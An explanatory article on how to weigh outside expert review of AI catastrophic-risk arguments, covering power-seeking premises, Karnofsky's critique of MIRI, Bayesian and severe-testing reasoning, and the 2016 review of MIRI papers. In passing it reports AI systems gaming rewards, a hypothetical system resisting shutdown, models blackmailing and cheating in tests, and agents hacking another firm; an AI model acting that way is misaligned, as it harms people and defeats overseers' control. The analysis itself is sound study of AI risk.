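# External review of AI risk arguments: when expert scrutiny is evidence that a research programme is on track

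## AI risk arguments, research programmes and kinds of outside review

External review of AI risk arguments is the assessment of those arguments, and of the research based on them, by people who neither belong to the research effort nor depend on its success. The arguments concern the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) kills much of humanity or permanently takes control of its future. Institutes and grant-makers that work on this possibility have repeatedly asked computer scientists, philosophers and forecasters to check their reasoning. Supporters then cite favourable verdicts as evidence that the work is sound, and critics cite unfavourable ones against it. Some of these inferences are good, but others fail because the reviewer examined a different claim from the one in dispute or would have given the same verdict regardless of the work's quality.

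### The argument for catastrophic risk

The worry is older than the field. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, trace the idea from Good to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* brought it to a wide public in 2014. One leading version today comes from another philosopher, Joe Carlsmith. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets it out as a list of premises about the world by 2070, which condense into five steps:

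1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make and carry out plans, and that are powerful enough to matter on a world scale.
2. Companies and governments have strong incentives to build them.
3. A system whose goals match what people intend (an "aligned" system) is much harder to build than a misaligned one that still looks attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems seek power over people.
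5. People fail to stop them, and humanity loses control of its future for good.

Thorstad lists separately the premise that such a loss would be a catastrophe, which some philosophers deny.

Most of the dispute is about alignment and power-seeking. One argument for expecting a very capable system to have bad goals starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that any goal can go with any level of intelligence. Greater intelligence therefore doesn't ensure kinder aims. Another argument is that training instils goals imprecisely, and Thorstad collects some of the standard examples. One agent was rewarded for keeping the number of visibly dry tomato plants low, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another had learned to open chests with keys, but in an environment full of keys it collected the keys and ignored the chests.

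The step to power-seeking depends on what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, the idea that some means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any end. In his example, a system whose only goal is to make paperclips would have reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't make paperclips while it is off.

Thorstad grants that power would help with a great many goals but denies that much follows from this, because agents usually have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. He gives himself as an example, since money would serve many of his ends and he still does not rob banks. He thinks an argument for catastrophe must show that a wide range of AI systems would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity, and he finds no published argument that does so. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a philosophy paper on the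 same inference, doubts the objection that a moderate amount of power might be enough for most purposes, and concludes that the step from misaligned AI to takeover deserves at least to be taken seriously. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023, thought it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that it is nil, a judgement that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes.

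### Research programmes and four meanings of "on track"

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos used the term "research programme" for a body of work built on a few core assumptions, with secondary assumptions that researchers can change without abandoning the whole. An assumption is core if there would be no reason to do the research if it were false.

The Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell a research programme's core from its secondary assumptions. Many readers thought that its case depended on a "hard takeoff", a jump to vastly superhuman AI too fast for anyone to react, and both the institute's name and its research summary suggested this. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, denied it. His *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012) gave a different core: machines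 will eventually perform most tasks; they will not necessarily do what people like; there are ways to raise the odds that they do; and people should start on them now. On this account, a good objection to hard takeoff would undermine only a secondary assumption, though an important one, because a slow transition leaves later researchers more time. A proof that no early work could help would leave the institute with no reason to exist. Muehlhauser drew this distinction only after a critic had attacked, so it is weaker evidence of what the core was than a distinction published beforehand would have been.

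Someone who calls a programme "on track" may mean that its premises are true, that completing its agenda would reduce the risk, that the work is making progress, or that the team is competent. A reviewer can accept some of these claims and doubt others. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the institute's staff. According to the notes that GiveWell (2011) published, he agreed that AI with the wrong goals could threaten human existence, but was still "a pretty long way from sold" on the team and the approach. Three months later he returned to his doubt about the agenda in a telephone call with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the institute. In the transcript that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited together, he said the institute's work looked a bit like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use. Dario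 Amodei, also on the call, questioned the premises. He suspected that the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would not apply at all to what happened.

Evidence can be sorted in the same way, by the question it bears on. Two former employees stole about $118,000 from the institute in a year when its budget was $541,080. The theft is a fair reason to doubt the management, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Muehlhauser's announcement that 2012 would bring more peer-reviewed publications than all earlier years combined was about progress, and it gave readers who thought the agenda misconceived no reason to change their minds.

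### Why outside opinion carries so much weight

Most fields have easier ways to test claims about safety. Engineers can establish that a bridge is safe because they know its materials well and the bridge has to do only a few things. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early survey by the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, explains why this approach may not work for AI: a highly capable AI agent would act in a wide variety of circumstances, and its abilities might change too quickly for people to manage it by trial and error. In the 2011 call, Tallinn said that nobody can correct a hard takeoff while it is happening or reverse it afterwards. If he is right, the evidence that settles the question will come too late to use, and if he is wrong, the absence of a catastrophe won't show it for decades, because one could still be to come.

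Parts of the argument can now be checked against observation. The Los Angeles Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), reported that in the summer of 2026 about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another firm to solve a problem. This is direct evidence on whether capable systems will use illegal means to reach an ordinary goal, but much weaker evidence on whether they could take lasting control from humanity, which no one can test by experiment.

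So people turn to experts. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to the International Business Times article *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. People repeat the number more readily than the caveat, but both are part of his judgement.

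### Kinds of review

Outside judgement comes in several forms, and they deliver different things.

- Journal peer review delivers a decision on whether a paper's reasoning and methods meet the standard of its field.
- A commissioned review, such as the one that Open Philanthropy arranged of MIRI's papers in 2016, delivers detailed assessments of a particular piece of work by readers whom the sponsor has chosen.
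- A survey delivers the spread of opinion across a large group, whose members may have given the question a few minutes' thought.
- A forecasting panel delivers probabilities for specific future events, which the organisers can score as the dates pass.
- An adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents design together, delivers an agreed account of where they differ and of what findings would move either side.
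- A criticism prize, such as the AI Worldview Prize that a funder called the Future Fund announced in 2022, delivers the best objections that people will write for money.

The headline figure from a review can hide which question the reviewers answered. Since 2016 the research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. In the latest round, held in late 2024 and reported in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, up from 5% a year earlier. The Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reported the method along with the number. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and 2,052 people replied. The sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies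 now publish less at the venues from which it was drawn. The wording of the questions also mattered a great deal. The answer was 2042 for the year in which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation, which sounds nearly the same.

Two kinds of review can also be combined. The 2023 survey round was published in a peer-reviewed journal as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues. The journal's referees could vouch for the sampling and the statistics, but not for the foresight of the 2,778 respondents.

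Results from forecasting panels can be misreported. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced a standing panel of AI experts, the institute's report first presented one result as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. After readers objected, the institute restored the wording of the original question, which asked what percentage of the panel's members would say that the world by then most resembled the "rapid" scenario. The average expert's answer was 23%. The 23% is therefore a forecast of the panel's later opinion, which can differ a good deal from a forecast about AI.

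### Karnofsky's challenge to the Singularity Institute

Before most of these reviews existed, people kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky felt unqualified to judge its arguments, so he looked at who else accepted them. In the February 2011 interview, he told the institute's staff that famous people who should know more than he did mostly ignored it, and that the acquaintances best placed to judge disagreed with it along the same lines as he did. The staff pointed to Tallinn, who had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal and had not found one.

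He also asked for achievements that an outsider could recognise, such as patents, publications or products that sell. He reasoned that people with rare insight into AI should be able to use some of it to build a better translation program, and that trying would test them against something other than their own intuitions. The staff worried that useful knowledge about building AI might bring dangerous AI closer. In May, Tallinn objected that people do not require a cure for a terminal disease to have an application in some other area.

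On 11 May 2012 Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which raised three objections to the institute's argument, including that it neglected the difference between AI that acts and AI that only reports. He also criticised the organisation itself. If it had argued such enormous claims well, he wrote, it ought to have more impressive endorsements. Supporters had pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he had found no statement on record in which either agreed with the institute's specific views, and what he had heard of their talks suggested that they did not. He also complained of "resistance to feedback loops", saying that the institute had passed up chances to test itself, had stated goals such as publishing more papers, and gave low priority to engaging its critics. Finally, he thought that its staff and supporters believed,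 without good evidence, that they were unusually rational, and that the institute tended to blame rejection of its arguments on other people's inferior rationality. If accurate, this is the most damaging of his complaints, because people who explain rejection that way cannot learn anything from a review.

Karnofsky then listed what would change his mind, which critics seldom do. On-record endorsements of the institute's arguments from Thiel and Kurzweil would shift his view somewhat, as would more impressive achievements. He did not promise to read comments, but he promised to read and carefully consider up to 50,000 words of reply if the institute had authorised them and cleared them for publication. Poor material would lower his opinion of the institute, so its leaders had reason to choose well. His criterion for endorsements was the weak one, because he could decide afterwards whether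 an endorsement from anyone other than Thiel and Kurzweil qualified. He set no standard for these comparable to the one he had given for achievements in the 2011 interview, where he explained an impressive achievement as something that many have tried to do and few have managed.

Muehlhauser had seen a draft and had already replied that the complaints were mostly either correct, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this admission in the institute's favour. In his full reply on 10 July, Muehlhauser conceded that the lack of endorsements was generally real and said that, to his knowledge, the institute had not tried very hard to get any, though he pointed out that the leading AI textbook gave several pages to the risk. On feedback, he agreed that the institute should test itself wherever it could, but thought commercial products would distract it from its mission.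 A forecast thirty years out also cannot be tested quickly. He added that the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, did the same kind of research and had earned peer-reviewed publications and awards. That rather supports Karnofsky's case, since it means that some outside tests had been available all along. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, Muehlhauser recalled that when he took over as director he telephoned the institute's own advisers, and most of them told him that nobody from the institute had ever asked them for advice before.

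The missing endorsements meant less than Karnofsky had supposed if the institute had hardly asked for any. He had assumed that some community of computer scientists had strong counterarguments and was not bothering to state them. He withdrew that assumption in 2016 in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI, he got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in AI risk, or afraid of seeming unserious, and did not have concrete reasons to dismiss it. Many of the points in *Superintelligence* seemed to be new to them. He concluded that no academic field could be treated as the one with the relevant expertise. His testimony is useful but not quite independent, because over the same years, as he acknowledges, he had grown more favourable to the effective altruism community,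 from which much of the concern about AI came, and readier to trust its arguments.

Endorsements of the kind Karnofsky found lacking have since appeared. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, who now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. That supports the premises, which Karnofsky had largely granted in the 2011 interview. His doubts then were about the team and the approach, and a warning about the danger, even from an eminent source, does not address them.

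## When a reviewer's verdict is evidence

How much a reviewer's verdict should change a reader's mind depends on how likely the reviewer would be to give it if the work were sound, compared with if it were unsound. Praise from someone who praises every paper is therefore weak evidence, as is an objection from someone who would have objected however sound the work was.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

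Bayes' rule is the theorem of probability that connects these two numbers with a reader's change of belief. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% corresponds to odds of 1 and 80% to odds of 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the rule in this form:

odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

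likelihood ratio = P(verdict if sound) ÷ P(verdict if unsound)

"Sound" must refer to one definite claim, such as that the programme's core assumptions are true, and "unsound" covers every way that claim could be false. A ratio above 1 should raise belief in the claim, a ratio below 1 should lower it, and a ratio of exactly 1 should leave it unchanged.

Doctors judge diagnostic tests by the likelihood ratio, which for a positive result is the share of sick people who test positive divided by the share of healthy people who do. A test that comes out positive for everyone catches every case of the disease, but its ratio is 1 and a doctor learns nothing from it. Similarly, a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every bad argument, but their objections don't help distinguish bad arguments from good ones.

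### Two reviews, worked through

Take a reader who gives a programme a 50% chance of being sound, and two reviews with invented figures.

The programme sends its first paper to academics who find fault with almost anything outside their own tradition. They have a 90% chance of objecting if the programme is sound and a 95% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio of an objection is therefore 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95, which lowers the reader's belief that the programme is sound only from 50% to 49%. Praise has a 10% chance if the programme is sound and a 5% chance if it is not, so its likelihood ratio is 2, and it would raise the reader's belief from 50% to 67%.

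For the second review, the programme asks people who know the subject to look for a fatal objection, one that would leave the main conclusion without support. There is a 70% chance that they will report one if the programme is unsound, and a 20% chance if it is sound, because reviewers make mistakes.

| Verdict | Probability if sound | Probability if unsound | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards | Chance of this verdict |
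|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First review: objection | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 49% | 92.5% |
| First review: praise | 10% | 5% | 2 | 67% | 7.5% |
| Second review: fatal objection | 20% | 70% | 0.29 | 22% | 45% |
| Second review: none found | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 73% | 55% |

Citing the objection from the first review strengthens a critic's case by one percentage point, however long and learned the objection is. The figures account only for the fact that somebody objected. If the objection's content persuades the reader, that is separate evidence. The second review is informative whatever its verdict.

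Two readers can agree on how strong a review's evidence is and still disagree about the programme, because they started from different beliefs. After a fatal objection in the second review, both should multiply their odds by 0.29. A reader who began at 90% should then be at 72%, and one who began at 10% should be at 3%.

### Why nobody can expect a review to confirm them

Before the first review, the reader has a 92.5% chance of ending at 48.6% and a 7.5% chance of ending at 66.7%. Weighted by those chances, the two outcomes contribute 45 and 5 percentage points, and their sum is 50%, exactly where the reader started. In the second review the contributions are 10 and 40, and the sum is again 50%. This holds for any figures, because the probability of a claim always satisfies

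P(sound) = P(verdict) × P(sound given the verdict) + P(no such verdict) × P(sound given no such verdict).

Yudkowsky, whose institute Karnofsky was criticising, named the principle in an essay, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Anyone who expects a review to raise their confidence on average has made a mistake, because they should have raised it already. They can have a good chance of a small gain, but only if it is balanced by a small chance of a large loss. The reader at 90% has a 75% chance of rising to 96% after the second review and a 25% chance of dropping to 72%.

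The principle applies only to a person's own belief. A supporter who is 90% confident can reasonably expect the second review to sway undecided readers, since by the supporter's own figures a reader at 50% will end at about 60% on average. It is therefore coherent to commission a review to persuade others, but not to become surer oneself.

Yudkowsky illustrates how people broke the rule with an example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. A bad life was taken as proof that the accused was guilty, but so was a good one, because witches supposedly try to seem virtuous. Both fear and calm in prison counted against her. Someone watching a single trial would have heard only half of this reasoning, which might have sounded sensible. Supporters of a research programme make the same mistake when they count praise as confirmation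 and attribute criticism to the critic's poor reasoning, as Karnofsky thought the Singularity Institute tended to do. One remedy is to write down the possible verdicts, and what each would mean, before the review. MIRI did forecast its reviewers' verdicts in 2016.

If praise would raise confidence in an organisation's arguments, its absence must lower it, though perhaps by very little. Suppose an organisation asks nobody for an endorsement, and the probability of receiving one anyway is 5% if its arguments are good and 2% if they are bad. If none arrives, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.98, and confidence that the arguments are good falls from 50% to 49%. Suppose instead that it asks twenty eminent people, and the probability of at least one endorsement is 80% if the arguments are good and 30% if they are bad. If none of them endorses it, confidence falls from 50% to 22%. Muehlhauser admitted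 that the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements, so its case is closer to the first example.

### Falsifiability

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that a scientific theory must rule something out, so that some possible observation would show it to be false. A theory that fits whatever happens is unfalsifiable, and its agreement with the facts is not evidence for it.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI trained by anything like current methods will have alien preferences and will kill everyone once it is powerful enough. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that this theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" because it makes predictions about future superintelligent systems but no testable ones about earlier systems. They have a stake in the dispute, since they run an AI company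 that critics like Yudkowsky and Soares attack.

Barnett and colleagues also dispute the evidence Yudkowsky and Soares offer, which includes AI models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or flattered their users. They argue that this behaviour is recognisably human, and so fits a theory of human-like drives better than one of alien drives. That is a claim about a likelihood ratio, and it is hard to reconcile with the charge that the theory is unfalsifiable. If the behaviour of present systems counts against the theory, the theory has consequences that people can check. They also treat the theory as testable when they say that it would most naturally lead one to expect AIs caught plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely if ever happens. The remaining charge is against the theory's defenders, who, according to Barnett and colleagues, have treated each new finding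 as compatible with what they said all along.

Applied to a review, Popper's demand is that some possible verdict must count against the programme. The reasoning of the witch trials clearly fails this test. But the test doesn't distinguish between the two worked reviews, because each has a verdict that lowers belief, one by a single point and the other by 28. It also works poorly for claims that are themselves probabilities. If someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, no single outcome can refute them.

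### Severe testing

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of science at Virginia Tech, made Popper's idea a matter of degree. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) says that data support a claim only if they agree with it and there is a high probability that the claim would not have passed so well if it were false. That probability is the severity of the test. It measures how thoroughly someone has probed the claim for error, not how probable the claim is, so it doesn't depend on the reader's prior belief. Even a diligent reviewer has not tested for a mistake if they lack the training to spot it.

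Mayo developed severity for statistical hypotheses, and applying it to a whole research programme stretches it, but the two worked reviews show how it differs from the Bayesian account. If the programme in the first review had been unsound, the academics would have objected 95% of the time, so their praise has a severity of 95%. If the second review finds nothing fatal, that verdict has a severity of 70%. Praise is therefore the better result by severity, but slightly the worse one by Bayes' rule, which raises belief to 67% after the praise and 73% after the clean verdict. The two measures disagree because the academics hardly ever praise sound work either, which affects the likelihood ratio but not the severity. For a reader who trusts these figures and wants to know how much to believe, Bayes' rule is the better guide here.

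Mayo's case against relying on likelihood ratios is stronger where people have selected the evidence. She has in mind a researcher who finds no benefit in a clinical trial and then searches the data for a subgroup of patients who did better. A programme does the same in external review if it asks one reviewer after another and publishes only the praise. Suppose it approaches twenty of the academics from the first review, and that they judge independently, which real reviewers often do not. The chance that at least one of them praises the work is 88% if the programme is sound and 64% if it is not. A reader who sees one favourable letter, without knowing how the programme obtained it, would wrongly take the likelihood ratio to be 2. The correct ratio is 1.4, which should raise belief that the programme is sound from 50% to only 58%. If the programme releases all twenty verdicts and only one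 is favourable, the ratio falls to 0.72 and belief to 42%.

So a Bayesian can handle selection, provided that she treats the evidence as "the programme showed me a favourable letter" rather than "a reviewer wrote one". Bayesians and Mayo disagree about cases where the whole record is public. A Bayesian then draws the same conclusion whether the programme had planned on twenty reviewers from the start or had planned to stop at the first favourable verdict. Mayo thinks the plan matters, because a programme that keeps going until it gets a favourable verdict would eventually get one whether it was sound or not. She grants that the danger is limited if there are just two precise hypotheses, fixed in advance, one of which must be true. In that case, the false one will come out ten times better supported than the true one at most one time in ten. But she replies that real problems seldom have only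 two hypotheses. Mayo and the Bayesians agree about unpublished verdicts, which probably do more harm in external review than flexible stopping does.

Her other complaint is that people compare a claim with too weak a rival. If someone sees a single white swan, the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white does infinitely better than the hypothesis that all swans are black, but that comparison doesn't test it against the hypothesis that 30% are white. It is easy to make the same mistake with reviews of AI risk arguments, because praise from a competent reader may show that the arguments are not nonsense without showing that they are right.

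The 70% in the second review could hide such a gap. It might be an average over two kinds of fatal error, each of which the reader gives a 25% chance before the review: crude ones, which the reviewers would find 95% of the time, and subtle ones, which they would find 45% of the time. After a clean verdict, the chance of a crude error is about 2%, but the chance of a subtle one is still 25%. The rise in the chance of soundness from 50% to 73% comes entirely from crude errors becoming less likely. Bayes' rule gives this result only if the reader has divided "unsound" into its kinds, and Mayo's insistence on asking which particular error a test could have caught is a good way to make people do so.

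### A real error that the conclusion does not need

All three accounts have difficulty with cases where a critic finds a real mistake and the programme's researchers correctly reply that their conclusion never depended on it.

A dispute of this sort followed *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. Its authors had built a model to forecast when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system able to do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. They offered money for criticism, and in June a writer who goes by titotal called the model bad in a long critique. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the authors acknowledged several mistakes, including a bug in the code that estimated how much AI was speeding up AI research. They paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson,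 and then defended the model.

Making titotal's direct corrections moved the median date by about nine months. Addressing everything the two critics had raised, along with a few fixes of the authors' own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The authors say they published the model partly to explain why they thought 2027 was plausible, and 30% is enough for that. But the claim that a superhuman coder was more likely than not by the end of 2027 depended on the errors, and the corrected model no longer supports it.

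Also, not every change of mind around that time should be credited to the critics. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, a commentary on the exchange, mentions that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, had moved his own median from 2027 to 2028 because of events since publication.

A mistake at METR, the research organisation whose measurements the *AI 2027* model extrapolates, comes closer to the pure case. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete half the time. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical error in these estimates. Correcting it cut the figures for recent models by up to 20% and those for earlier models by less. AI systems can still complete much longer tasks than they used to, but the correction slightly lowers the estimated speed of the increase because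 it reduced the figures for recent models most.

If a critic finds an error that makes no difference to the conclusion, then on a strict reading of Popper they have refuted one statement but not the conclusion, since the conclusion never implied that statement. This is correct, but it also makes it easy for the programme's defenders to dismiss criticism, because they can call any step inessential after it has been refuted.

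In Bayesian terms, the error can still be evidence in two ways. Careless authors make more mistakes of every kind, so a slip in a minor step raises the chance of one in a step that matters. But a critic who checked the whole argument and found only a minor slip has also failed to find anything worse, which counts in the programme's favour. Suppose the reviewers in the second review find no fatal objection but report a minor error, and that reviewers who find no fatal objection report a minor error with probability 60% if the programme is sound and 80% if it is not. The combined ratio is (0.80 × 0.60) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80), which is 2. A reasonable reader who accepts that the error is real would therefore still raise their belief from 50% to 67%, slightly less than the 73% that a clean verdict would have justified.

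A reviewer's favourable verdict is evidence for an argument only if the reviewer would probably have found a fatal flaw had there been one. According to Mayo (2004), a test indicates that an error is absent if the test had a very high probability of detecting it and didn't. A critic who stops at the first mistake has tested nothing after it. The *AI 2027* forecast used two methods, one extending METR's trend and the other built on a benchmark of AI research tasks, and titotal concentrated on the first. The authors can reasonably say that the first method survived a hard examination, with repairs, but they can't say the same of the second.

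### When nobody knows the probabilities

The figures above are invented, and a sceptic may say that no real ones exist. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts current estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 found from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before age six. Anyone could repeat his sums from the same records, but no such records exist for the end of humanity.

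The objection is serious against the prior, the reader's belief before the review. It is weaker against the likelihood ratio, which concerns how reviewers behave, because reviewers leave records. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people with quite different priors can agree on how strongly a hypothesis predicts some evidence if they know how often such evidence appears when the hypothesis is true. Even partial knowledge of that frequency can be enough.

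Suppose a reviewer has judged forty papers and objected to thirty-seven, and that twenty of the forty were sound, though we don't know which. Since the reviewer accepted only three papers, they must have objected to at least seventeen of the sound ones and at least seventeen of the unsound ones. If the record is a fair guide to the next case, the probability of an objection is between 85% and 100% whether the paper is sound or unsound, so the likelihood ratio of an objection is between 0.85 and 1.18. A reader who thought the paper was 50% likely to be sound will end somewhere between 46% and 54% after an objection. This reviewer's objections are therefore very weak evidence in either direction, and we can establish that without knowing either probability exactly. The bound is looser if only a few of the forty papers were sound. It also doesn't apply to this reviewer's praise, since all three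 accepted papers might have been sound, or none of them.

Where there is no record, the two sides can each write down their own estimates. A supporter might expect hostile academics to object with probability 95% if the programme is sound and 97% if it isn't, and a critic might say 80% and 86%. Although their estimates differ, the ratios are 0.98 and 0.93, both close to 1, so both sides would treat an objection as very weak evidence. Their ratios may also lie on opposite sides of 1, for example if the supporter believes that established academics object most fiercely to good new ideas and the critic believes that they object to bad ones. The same objection would then push the two further apart, so they would do better to find another reviewer before anyone spends money on this one.

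Rough probabilities can be enough to show that a review would be informative. Suppose people can agree only that reviewers have a 10% to 30% chance of finding a fatal objection if the programme is sound, and a 50% to 80% chance if it is not. A reader who initially gives the programme a 50% chance of being sound should lower that to between 11% and 38% if the reviewers find a fatal objection, and raise it to between 58% and 82% if they don't. These ranges are wide, but the direction of each change is clear because even the highest estimate of the chance of an objection to a sound programme is below the lowest estimate for an unsound one.

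## Predictions made before the verdict, and the 2016 review of MIRI's papers

A forecast of the reviewers' verdict is more useful if someone writes it down before the review takes place. Such an advance prediction makes supporters commit themselves while they could still be wrong. Once the verdict is known, they can sincerely find a reason why a sound programme would have received it, whatever it was, much as both fear and calm counted against the accused in the witch trials Spee described.

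After outside reviewers had judged several of MIRI's papers, Nate Soares, who ran MIRI in 2016, wrote that one of them was not particularly compelling on its own. He had told the funder before the review that an outside reviewer had only an 8% chance of calling this paper "good", so he evidently already held that view. Without such a prediction, this comment from the head of an institute with poor reviews would normally sound like an excuse.

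### Why one forecast is not enough

A single forecast shows only which verdict the forecaster expects. To show how strongly a verdict would support the claim that the programme has made progress, the forecaster has to estimate the verdict's probability twice, once assuming the programme has made progress and once assuming it has made none. The first estimate divided by the second is the likelihood ratio.

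Giving both numbers also prevents a programme from discounting criticism in advance without discounting praise too. If critics are equally likely to object with or without progress, then praise is also equally likely in both cases, and the programme can't later cite praise as evidence of progress.

Anyone can also check the pair of numbers for consistency. Suppose a director gives praise a 40% chance if there has been progress and a 10% chance if there has not, and is 80% sure there has. The director's overall probability of praise must then be 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%. If the director also puts that overall probability at 15%, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

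After the review, people know whether the praise came but not whether there was progress, so they can score the overall forecast but not the two conditional ones.

### The design of the 2016 review

Open Philanthropy organised the review to help decide how much money to give MIRI, whose work it found especially hard to evaluate. It chose five recent results from MIRI's "Agent Foundations" agenda, theoretical research on how an ideal reasoner would draw conclusions and make decisions. MIRI hoped this research would help people build AI systems whose reasoning they understood.

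- "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" shows how a system of formal logic can, within limits, trust proofs about systems very like itself. (HOL stands for higher-order logic, a language in which computers check proofs.) A program might use this to check a new version of itself before installing it.
- "Inductive Coherence" gives a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that respects the logical relations between them, before anyone knows which are true.
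- "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" gives a way to predict the results of long computations from patterns in earlier ones, even when the answers arrive later and later.
- "Optimal Predictors" was an unfinished draft on a related problem.
- "Logical Induction" was a new result that MIRI presented in person and asked the funder to keep confidential.

All but the HOL paper deal with what MIRI calls logical uncertainty. One reviewer used a very distant digit of π to explain the problem. Nobody has computed the digit, so a sensible person would give a probability of about 1/10 that it is a 7. But under the usual theory of probability, the answer must be either 0 or 1, because the digit follows from the definition of π.

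Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers to the funder. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Daniel Dewey, the funder's program officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and why it might matter for safety, and talked with MIRI's staff many times. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed "Logical Induction". Finally, the advisers and the funder's staff met for a day to compare impressions.

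The funder also states that it commissioned eight outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Its allocation by paper accounts for only seven, with one for the HOL paper, two for each of the other three papers, and none for "Logical Induction". Overlap can't explain the gap, because a reviewer who read two papers would bring the number of people below seven. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) confirms the allocation for the three finished papers. The missing reviewer must therefore have worked on "Optimal Predictors", whose reviews are not public, or have contributed in some way that the allocation leaves out. The funder's conclusions don't depend on this. It matters more that the public can read only nine (five by outsiders and four by advisers) of the fifteen reviews that the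 allocation implies for the four papers.

Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked the outside academics whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new, how hard they were to get, and how much they improved understanding of reasoning with limited time for deduction. He asked only the advisers whether the papers would make AI safer. They also had to judge how much progress the papers made on MIRI's agenda, whatever they thought of the agenda.

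### Soares's forecasts

Before sending out the papers, Beckstead asked Soares to predict the reviews on a scale of "good", "meh", "bad" and "I don't know what this is", and to say which results the funder should treat as informative. Beckstead explained that having the predictions first might help the funder interpret the results. Soares published his reply in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). He warned that he had not thought very hard about the numbers, and he gave none for "I don't know what this is".

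| Paper | Outside academics: good / meh / bad | Advisers, on progress: good / meh / bad | Advisers, on importance for AI risk: good / meh / bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% / 60% / 20% | 45% / 40% / 15% | 20% / 35% / 45% |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 8% / 57% / 35% | A little lower than for "Inductive Coherence" | Similar to "Inductive Coherence" |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 25% / 35% / 40% | Similar, but more chance of "not sure" | Similar |
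| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 10% / 65% / 25% | 50% / 25% / 25% | 15% / 30% / 55% |

Soares also predicted what the reviewers would say. He expected most readers of "Inductive Coherence" to find it well written and correct, but to doubt that the mathematics was hard and to wonder what it was for. He thought readers of "Asymptotic Convergence" would complain that it ignored obvious simplifications from the field of online learning, which studies prediction from a stream of data. He expected most outsiders not to understand the HOL paper, and a few to dismiss it as attempting something that Gödel's theorems make impossible.

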